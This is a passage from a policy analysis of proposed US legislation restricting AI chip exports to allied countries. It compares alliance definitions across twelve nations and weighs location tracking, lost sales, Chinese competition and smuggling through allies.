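- meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and remote access;
- check who its customers are;
- pass a yearly audit or attest that it complies.

Commerce would also have to add a preference for chips from factories that support American manufacturing, which would not affect whether the chips stay in Riyadh.

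Like the bill, the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 required American companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, but it also limited how much a company could put in any one country outside a group of 18 favoured countries. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed up to 70,000 of them in Thailand under that rule, compared with 500,000 under the bill.

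According to Khawam, the apparent aim is to tie partner countries to American AI technology before they turn to Chinese alternatives. There is also the security argument behind BIS's November 2026 exemption for American-owned buyers, which is that American officials have more power over an American owner. But the host government still controls the police and the power supply, and a company that wants to keep its building may struggle to refuse the government's requests.

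### The bill in December 2026

Congress attached a negotiated version to the defence authorisation bill for 2027, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text five days later. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days, so the measures were close to becoming law.

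Negotiators softened the April text, which had required Commerce to refuse the most powerful chips to China with no end date. The new version bans them for at least 18 months, according to Banks's summary in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that the bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS introduced such a requirement in November, but a later administration would find an act of Congress harder to drop.

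Banks's summary mentions neither allied countries nor trusted American companies, but it covers only the main provisions, so negotiators may have kept both. If they kept the April wording, the definition would determine only which countries Commerce must consider when deciding whether to widen the exemption. The U.S. House of Representatives' earlier *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) used the phrase "allies of the United States" in the corresponding provision without defining it, which would have let Commerce choose which countries counted.

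### Checking where the chips are

Whatever list a government uses, it needs to know whether chips stay in the countries on it, and the Chip Security Act would help. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton's version would require advanced chips to have a way to track their location, and exporters would have to notify the government if chips had gone astray or someone had tampered with them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March. According to Faisal, the measure in the defence bill would let Commerce choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring could depend much more on the data-centre operator's own records.

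One way to check a chip's location is to time how fast it responds to a secure server nearby, as BIS proposed in the Diffusion Rule. How well this works depends on geography. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a round trip takes a signal at least 13 milliseconds. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, but it could easily be in Johor or on the Indonesian island of Batam, both within about 30 kilometres of Singapore. Taipei is only about 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast, so a chip there would have to respond within about 1.3 milliseconds to show it was not in mainland China, which leaves little room for ordinary network delays.

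The method is therefore well suited to helping the American government check whether a chip in Southeast Asia has gone to China. It is worse at enforcing a rule that allows chips in Singapore but not in Malaysia. It also doesn't show who is renting the chip.

Regular location checks could still show how many of the chips delivered to a country are missing, a figure BIS has never published for any country. Officials could then drop countries from a list for losing chips and add others for keeping them. They might also need a list less, because they could allow sales to a country they trusted only moderately and stop those sales if chips began to disappear.

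In September, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the Cotton bill out of the defence bill. They argued that even the impression of deeper government control would make foreign buyers distrust American products. Nvidia has since weakened that argument. According to Faisal, it announced at the end of November that companies outside the United States that buy its chips to rent them out would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

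### Twelve countries and six tests

The table applies the main definitions of an ally to twelve countries. The last column covers a company that wants to install AI chips in the country where it is headquartered.

| Country | US defence treaty | Major non-NATO ally or defence partner | Wassenaar member | A:5 | 2025 list | Bill's definition | Chip licence needed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
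| Japan | Yes | Ally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poland | Yes | In NATO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Switzerland | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Taiwan | No | Treated as an ally | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Israel | No | Ally | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| India | No | Defence partner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | Yes | In NATO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | No | Security cooperation partner | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
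| Thailand | Yes | Ally | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Rio Treaty only | Ally | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Ally | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| UAE | No | Defence partner | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, except approved recipients |

Only Japan passes every test. The 2025 list admits two of the twelve countries and the bill's definition admits nine.

Official titles are the worst guide to which countries can buy chips freely. All five countries whose companies need a licence hold some kind of American security title. The United States often gives these titles as a substitute for a defence treaty, so a title can indicate a more distant relationship as well as a friendly one.

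Defence treaties do little better. If Brazil's treaty counts, whether a country has one correctly predicts the licence rule for six of the twelve, no better than chance. The 2025 list gets seven right, A:5 gets nine, and Wassenaar membership and the bill's definition get ten each. Most of the twelve are hard cases, unlike France, which passes every test that applies to it, so these scores would be higher for a random sample.

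A rule that allowed sales only to treaty allies would end licence-free sales to Switzerland, Taiwan, Israel and India. Taiwan is the most awkward case because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips there. The United States would be forbidding a company in Taipei to buy chips made in a factory an hour's drive away. The rule would need an exception for Taiwan from the first day, and India and Israel would then ask for their own.

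The same rule would have to admit Türkiye, although both Japan's list of trusted countries and the 2025 chip list left it out. The United States also removed Türkiye from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 because it had bought Russian air-defence missiles. The rule would exclude Switzerland, which has no commitment to defend other countries, even though servers may well be safer there than in Türkiye.

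The bill treats Thailand and Brazil differently, although both are major non-NATO allies and both came under the licence requirement in November 2026. Brazil is in Group A because it belongs to the groups that control missile and nuclear technology, while Thailand belongs to none of the groups.

The bill freezes its list of allied countries on a particular date, so later BIS decisions would not change it. Singapore would still be an allied country even if BIS carried out its threat of downgrades and removed it from Group A. The UAE, which BIS promoted in July, would not become one. Freezing the list stops officials from adding a country in return for investment, but it also stops them from removing one that lets chips leak, unless Congress changes the law.

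Saudi Arabia and the UAE get the same result on every test except A:5, so none of the other tests would have predicted their different access to chips.

### The case for selling only to allies

Supporters of an allies-only rule want to keep computing power in friendly countries, as Jake Sullivan did when he defended the Diffusion Rule. Khawam quotes Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, who calls the shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States in AI. McGuire wants to stop all AI chip exports to China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared such exports to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Khawam points out that American AI developers also have a commercial interest in these limits, because they compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

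Most of these arguments are about China. They justify refusing chips to Brazil or India only if the chips would end up serving China, or if either country might later turn against the United States. The second risk is smaller for chips than for most military technology. A fighter aircraft can stay in service for 40 years, while an AI chip falls far behind the newest models in about five, and few countries change sides that quickly. So the argument for keeping computing power in friendly countries supports selling to a fairly long list of them, with strict limits on what Chinese customers can buy or rent from them.

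A second argument is that a shorter list would leave fewer places to police, which would help because BIS has few officers abroad. A treaty test that excludes the Rio Treaty would admit 36 countries, and the bill's definition would admit 49. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal. Refusing to sell to a country removes one smuggling route, but the same officers would still have to watch the remaining countries, where BIS now keeps the fewest records.

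Supporters of limits also see access to chips as leverage, which seems to have worked on Israel under the Diffusion Rule. This leverage depends on countries being able to get onto the list. A strict rule based on defence treaties gives them no practical way to do so, since Switzerland, for example, is not going to join NATO to buy AI chips. If the list is based on export controls, governments can qualify by adopting the required controls.

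David Sacks, as White House AI czar, used leverage to argue for the opposite policy. He held that the United States has more influence over China if Chinese AI systems run on American chips than if China builds its own. The two theories are compatible in principle, because a seller can threaten both to withhold a first shipment and to stop later ones. But Sacks's version works only if the buyer lets itself become dependent, which China has been careful to avoid. China told its companies not to buy the H20 in 2025, and when Washington then approved the stronger H200, it told them to pause their orders. Khawam reports that China later gave conditional approvals, but reportedly made companies buy domestic chips as well.

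### Lost sales

Huang publicly opposed the House version of the bill in January 2026, and chipmakers have the most to lose from any strict rule. Their immediate loss of sales to China would be modest. Nvidia said H200 sales there made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. It has since stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China. Faisal reports, however, that it still made $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

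A strict allies-only rule would cost much more, because it would block sales to customers who want the newest chips and can pay for them. The 70,000 GB300s that Commerce authorised for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025 would be worth $2.8 billion at $40,000 each. The deal with Qatar is larger. None of the three Gulf states has a defence treaty with the United States or counts as an allied country under the bill.

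Supporters can reply that a chip not sold in Doha can be sold in Texas. The same assumption underlies the April text's rule on sales to China, which would require Commerce to certify that an export would not reduce the supply for American buyers. The reply holds as long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes. If supply catches up with demand, each refused customer would mean lost revenue, and chipmakers would have less money to develop their next chips. An exemption for American-owned data centres would also recover some of the sales, because local companies could rent chips from Amazon or Microsoft instead of buying them.

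### A turn to Chinese chips and models

Sacks and other critics warn that strict controls give customers to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, but for now those companies are limited mainly by how many chips they can supply. Under BIS's January 2026 rule, China could have bought nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, which Khawam estimates is roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. That implies Chinese output in 2026 equal to about 450,000 H200s, or about 120,000 GB300s by TPP, which is fewer than the 200,000 in Nscale's contract with Microsoft alone.

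China would have to give up nearly 30% of that output to replace Humain's 35,000 GB300s. It has a strong reason not to, because its own AI developers are short of chips. Alibaba's top AI scientist said in January that Chinese companies had at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within five years, mainly because they lack computing power.

The production figure is a forecast from early in the year, and a rule written now would still apply in later years, when Chinese factories may make far more chips. TPP also leaves out memory and networking, which affect how useful a chip is. But Chinese output would have to grow severalfold before Huawei could supply both large data centres abroad and developers at home.

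Sacks's argument is in some ways stronger for third countries than for China. China is building its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media in January that importing Nvidia chips would not weaken the country's resolve to innovate on its own. Brazil and Thailand have no such industry to protect and would mostly buy Nvidia's chips if they could. Refusing to sell to them would create new demand for Chinese chips, even if Huawei could not meet much of it for several years.

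Smaller orders are a more immediate problem. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a ministry in Brasília can download one and run it on a few hundred chips, which Huawei could spare. The ministry's engineers would then learn to work with Chinese hardware, and the next order might be larger. An allies-only rule could avoid this by exempting small orders, as the Diffusion Rule did. But selling American chips does not stop anyone from using Chinese models, since the published weights run on Nvidia's chips too.

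### Resentment

Excluded governments would probably resent a strict rule more than Poland resented the Diffusion Rule, because it would refuse sales that the Diffusion Rule only limited and would imply that the excluded countries are not allies. Thailand could accept a licensing category more easily than a public statement that it is not an American ally. The government writing the rule could avoid some of the offence by calling the list something else.

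China's government also objected earlier in 2026, warning in a statement quoted by Roll Call that measures like the three in the defence bill would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order". It would presumably say the same about any effective export control. Objections from the Netherlands and Poland matter more because an embargo needs their cooperation.

There is some evidence that governments adapt once a rule is in force. Malaysia and Thailand both promised to look more closely at their data centres within weeks of the November licence requirement. They had little choice, and their promises may not last. An allies-only rule would also give them less chance of getting chips than a licence requirement does, and a government that expects refusal whatever it does has no reason to send customs officers to inspect data centres.

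### Leaks through allies

The objection with the best historical support is that allies leak too, as Japan and Norway did in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case. In the alleged chip diversions of recent years, the companies involved were based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the definitions would have dealt with those four countries differently:

| Test | Countries on the alleged routes that it would have admitted |
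|---|---|
| Defence treaty | Thailand |
| Bill's definition | Singapore |
| Wassenaar membership | None |
| A:5 | None |
| 2025 list | None |

Tests based on export controls perform well here partly because of hindsight. Smugglers set up where they could buy chips without a licence. If Southeast Asia had been closed, they would have looked for a front company in Greece or Poland, and an ally with a large data-centre industry and no licence requirement would have suited them well.

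The record only partly supports one possible argument for an allies-only rule, that allies are easier to work with after a leak is discovered. Japan, a treaty ally, at first denied the American charges in the Toshiba case, while Singapore, which has no defence treaty with the United States, let American officials inspect Megaspeed.

Location checks would deal with leaks better, because they work the same way in Warsaw as in Bangkok. They would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an allied country, which is legal below BIS's limit. A strict rule on where chips may be sold would push more of the world's data centres into allied countries, and Chinese customers would rent computing power there.
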